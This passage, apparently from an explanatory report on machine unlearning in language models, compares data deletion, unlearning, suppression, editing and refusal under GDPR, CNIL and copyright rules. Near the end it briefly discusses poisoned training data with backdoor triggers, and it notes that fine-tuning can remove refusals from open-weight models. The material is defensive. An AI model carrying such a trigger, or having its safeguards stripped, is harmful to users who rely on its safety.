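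Yoon and colleagues defend a definition based on retraining, even though retraining a large model is often impossible. They argue that a goal can be worth naming even if it is hard to reach, and that researchers can use a substitute for the retrained model if they say so. They suggest repeating only the fine-tuning, retraining a smaller model, or using the last version saved before the forget set entered training. These substitutes can mislead. For example, if Varn's posts entered halfway through training, the version saved before them also lacks everything else the model learned in the second half.

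Another objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong standard of comparison, since it can give made-up answers or, as in Varn's case, still name Riga. Yoon and colleagues reply that data unlearning was never meant to guarantee that a model answers accurately or declines to answer. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't help Varn.

### Keeping the word and adding qualifiers

The remaining proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier commits an author to a particular guarantee and reference model.

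This concession removes most of the case for renaming. The fault they describe is that authors' claims don't match their tests, and reserving a word would not prevent that. An author could still leave out the retrained model and put "machine unlearning" in the title.

Their replacement names also don't cover the aim of removing a fact from a model, whichever records taught it. Suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal are all ways of changing how a model responds. Deeb and Roger's test measures progress towards removal without a retrained model, by checking whether training on some target facts brings back others. If a method passed every such test, "knowledge unlearning" would describe it better than "suppression" or "machine unlearning" in the narrow sense, neither of which would be accurate.

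The broad term can mislead readers. A regulator who reads that a company has "unlearned" someone's data may assume that the data no longer has any effect on the model. Developers can reduce this risk by stating what they compared the model with and how they tried to recover the data.

Specialists had not agreed on what counts as unlearning by July 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought researchers together with data protection regulators. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) describes a strict definition that covers retraining and parameter changes, and a broad one that also covers filters. The researchers did agree that developers were mostly using filters, and that neither retraining nor parameter changes were yet a routine way to unlearn.

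### Removing data and limiting outputs

Bogen and colleagues divide the field by goal. They use "removal" for eliminating the effect of training data on a model's parameters (data unlearning) and "suppression" for keeping content out of its outputs.

Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. If a developer deletes every record that contains someone's phone number and retrains the model, the new model will still have been trained on many other phone numbers and could generate that one. A user might also give a retrained model a woman's address and a few other details, then ask about her health. The model may combine these details with patterns from similar people's records and correctly infer an illness, even though its training data included no record about her. Conversely, a filter that blocks the phone number doesn't change the model's parameters, so it would probably not satisfy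 a law that required the developer to remove the data's influence.

Deleting more data is a crude way to prevent such outputs. To stop an image model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might delete all comic books, spiders, human figures and anything red or blue. The model would lose far more than Spiderman, because a concept learned across many records doesn't correspond to a distinct set of them. Deleting records can still help, since *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering the pretraining data made hazardous knowledge much harder to restore.

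Bogen and colleagues advise developers to work out which goal a particular law serves before choosing a method. They expect courts and regulators to accept reasonable efforts, since no method can guarantee perfect results.

### A person's request for erasure

Varn could base her request on Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). People can use it to require an organisation to erase "personal data concerning" them without undue delay on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and an objection that the organisation has no overriding reason to reject. The organisation can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, scientific research, legal claims and certain other purposes. The article does not refer to trained models.

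The main European guidance on that question is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the regulation applied consistently across countries. The Board rejects the view that a trained model never contains personal data, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract such data or obtain it through queries, using any means that people are reasonably likely to use. National authorities have to judge this case by case.

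This standard is closer to a test for hidden knowledge than to a comparison with retraining. A model that suppresses Varn's birthplace could fail it if a realistic attack recovers the city. Publishing the parameters would presumably widen the range of attacks an authority must consider.

The EDPB mentions unlearning only among possible safeguards that go beyond a developer's legal duties. For example, a developer could let people report that a model recites their data, then reproduce the problem and try to make the model unlearn the data. The EDPB also lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but doesn't decide whether removal or suppression would satisfy Article 17. If a developer used data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase it. If that is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided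 the measure is proportionate.

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers that the right to erasure covers both the training data and any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. It says the developer can check whether a model has memorised someone's data by querying the model and asking the person for prompts that bring the data out.

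If the developer still has the training data, CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy. The developer can collect requests and retrain periodically, but must respond to each request within one month, which can be extended by two, so filters may be needed until the next retraining. Filters can also replace retraining that would be disproportionate, but only if the developer shows that users cannot get round them. CNIL prefers filters that catch personal data in general to filters based on a list of people who have asked for erasure, because the list's effect on the outputs might help an attacker identify those people.

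Whether a remedy is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data is and how much the remedy costs. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that gives users correct information about public figures' roles. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, details of a person's insurance settlement appear in the outputs of a model for insurance companies, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL warns that as unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

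Neither authority has set a figure for how much a model may leak or how expensive retraining must be before filters are enough. CNIL's guidance comes from only one country, and courts may disagree with regulators. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that the company's court challenge later succeeded.

A proposed amendment to the GDPR would allow a similar compromise for sensitive data, such as information about health. A developer would have to remove such data from a model or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the outputs and away from third parties (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, in the *Cyprus Mail*). The European Commission's main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer the model (quoted by Out-Law News). The rule was still a proposal in June 2026, when the think tank CERRE recommended in *Making Data Protection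 Fit for the Age of AI* framing it as a duty that applies throughout a model's lifecycle.

In their paper's slides, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No pair the GDPR with retraining. Retraining suits someone who objects that a developer used their records without consent. Bogen and colleagues note that such a person may not need output suppression.

Varn's complaint is about the fact itself. Under the GDPR, personal data includes any information relating to an identifiable person, so the report of her prize in document 4 is also her personal data, although freedom of expression may protect the report. Retraining the model without her posts would therefore meet only part of the request she could make.

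She needs data deletion for her three posts, so that future models don't learn from them, and knowledge unlearning for her birthplace. Until a method can remove the fact reliably, a filter is the most realistic option, and the developer should tell her that the model may still contain it. There is some precedent for accepting suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

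### A copyrighted book

Suppose Varn later finds that the chatbot reproduces pages from one of her novels. US copyright protects her expression but not the facts and ideas in the book. The developer therefore has to stop the model from producing text substantially similar to hers, but the model can still retain the information that the novel exists and who wrote it. Yoon and colleagues pair copyright takedowns with suppression in their slides, which fits this complaint.

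The test should also fit the request. Gray and Smith point out that a method meant to prevent exact recitation needs a test for recitation rather than for summaries. By that standard, MUSE's questions about a book's content test for more forgetting than Varn's complaint requires.

Suppression will still make mistakes. Courts judge substantial similarity work by work, and Bogen and colleagues explain that no program can calculate it reliably. A filter also needs information about the book to recognise it. It cannot reliably tell an infringing copy from a parody or a review, which the law may allow.

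Retraining without the book might not prevent infringement either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include personal photographs from places such as Disney World.

If Varn objects to the use of her book in training, and not just to the recitation, she is asking for data unlearning. Whether she has a right to it may depend on whether the training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The developer might retrain without the book, find that the new model produces similar text, and argue that her book did not cause the original output. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or derivative works may remain in the data. They are also cautious about the opposite result, where the new model does not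 produce similar text, because training is partly random.

### Hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights

Yoon and colleagues match requests made for safety with refusal. This suits a chatbot whose developer controls access, but users of a model with public weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The developer of such a model needs to use knowledge unlearning that withstands fine-tuning or, better still, keep the model from learning the knowledge during pretraining.

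The request must therefore specify which subjects the model should lose and how much fine-tuning the removal should withstand. Data unlearning is a poor standard here because nobody can list the records responsible for the model's knowledge of a subject. Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a school chemistry course. A model retrained without any specialist papers might still derive them, and removing all school chemistry would be excessive.

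Even after successful unlearning, a user can paste in a dangerous recipe found elsewhere and ask the model to explain the difficult steps. The model might also provide a detail that is harmless on its own but completes what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues note that multiple-choice benchmarks such as WMDP don't test for this kind of help. Better unlearning cannot prevent it entirely, because the danger depends partly on what the user knows and intends.

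### An outdated fact

If a model names a former prime minister as the current one, the developer needs model editing. Unlearning the old name would leave the model without an answer, or with a guess. It would also damage the model's answers about who led the country at the time, which users may ask about. The developer has to specify the new answer, the date from which it is true and the related answers that should change with it. For a chatbot that searches the web, supplying a current page may be enough.

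A model may make a false statement about a private person, such as CNIL's example of wrongly attributing a crime to someone or describing them as dead. The old answer was never true, so the developer should both correct it and test whether the model can still produce it. Data unlearning may not help, because the model could have invented the claim even if no training record states it.

### Poisoned training data

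Poisoned data is the clearest case for data unlearning, because a model retrained without the attacker's examples would not respond to the trigger. Yoon and colleagues recommend measuring how often the trigger still works. If the developer saved a copy of the model before training on the attacker's examples, they can resume training from that copy without those examples.

Finding the records is often harder than unlearning them. Suppose an attacker planted 100 examples and the developer found 90. Perfect data unlearning of those 90 would give a model still trained on the other ten, which might respond to the trigger even though the unlearning met its definition. The developer would then have to find the missing examples or target the behaviour directly, for instance by training the model to ignore the trigger.

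### The five tasks compared

Several of these requests need more than one task. The table compares what each task requires and what a developer can claim if it succeeds.

| Task | What the developer must specify | Standard of comparison | What changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | The records to erase | A store without those records | The stored data, but not the trained model | Future training from that store will not use the records |
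| Data unlearning | The records and the original training procedure | Models retrained without the records | The model's parameters | With a proof, the distribution of models matches retraining exactly or within stated limits; the same information may remain from other records |
| Knowledge unlearning | The information, which related facts and clues to include, and what to keep | No agreed reference model; ideally one that lacks the information but keeps everything else | The model's parameters | No general proof; the developer can claim only that specified attempts at recovery failed |
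| Model editing | The question, the new answer and the related answers that should change | The new answer where the edit applies, and the original model elsewhere | Usually the parameters, sometimes an added memory | The model gives the new answer in the cases tested; the old one may remain inside it |
| Refusal training | Which requests to decline, from whom and in what words | The developer's policy | The parameters, mainly to change how the model responds | The model declines in the cases tested; the knowledge may remain |
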